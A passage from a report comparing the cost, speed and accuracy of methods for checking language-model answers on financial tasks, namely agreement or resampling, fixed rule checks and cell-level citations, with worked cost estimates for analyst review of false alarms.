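In this test, agreement was the slowest, most expensive and least accurate method, although Guo and colleagues used a weak version of it. Prices have changed since GPT-4o, but the methods are likely to stay in the same order by cost.

Fixed rules need even less computing. The algebra checks by Elimelech and colleagues don't take up graphics chips that the language model needs. Beskorovainyi's entry in the FinReason Cup used only rules and processed all 680 cases in 1.4 seconds. It got 95.3% right in the final test, compared with 97.8% for the winners. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and this entry depended on filings whose figures were already labelled.

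Resampling becomes much more expensive on long tasks. GPT-5.4 took about an hour to build one of the financial models in *FrontierFinance*, at a cost of $14.84. Building it eight more times would cost about $119, and the operator would still need a way to compare nine spreadsheets with different layouts. Reviewing a single spreadsheet took an expert more than two and a half hours.

For short answers, reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the checks. Suppose *FinGround* checks 1,000 answers and raises 50 false alarms, and an analyst who costs $60 an hour needs three minutes to review each one. The checks would cost $3 and the reviews $150. The analysts in the pilot preferred citations to a single table cell because they could verify a figure in seconds instead of minutes. At 20 seconds per false alarm, the reviews would cost about $17.
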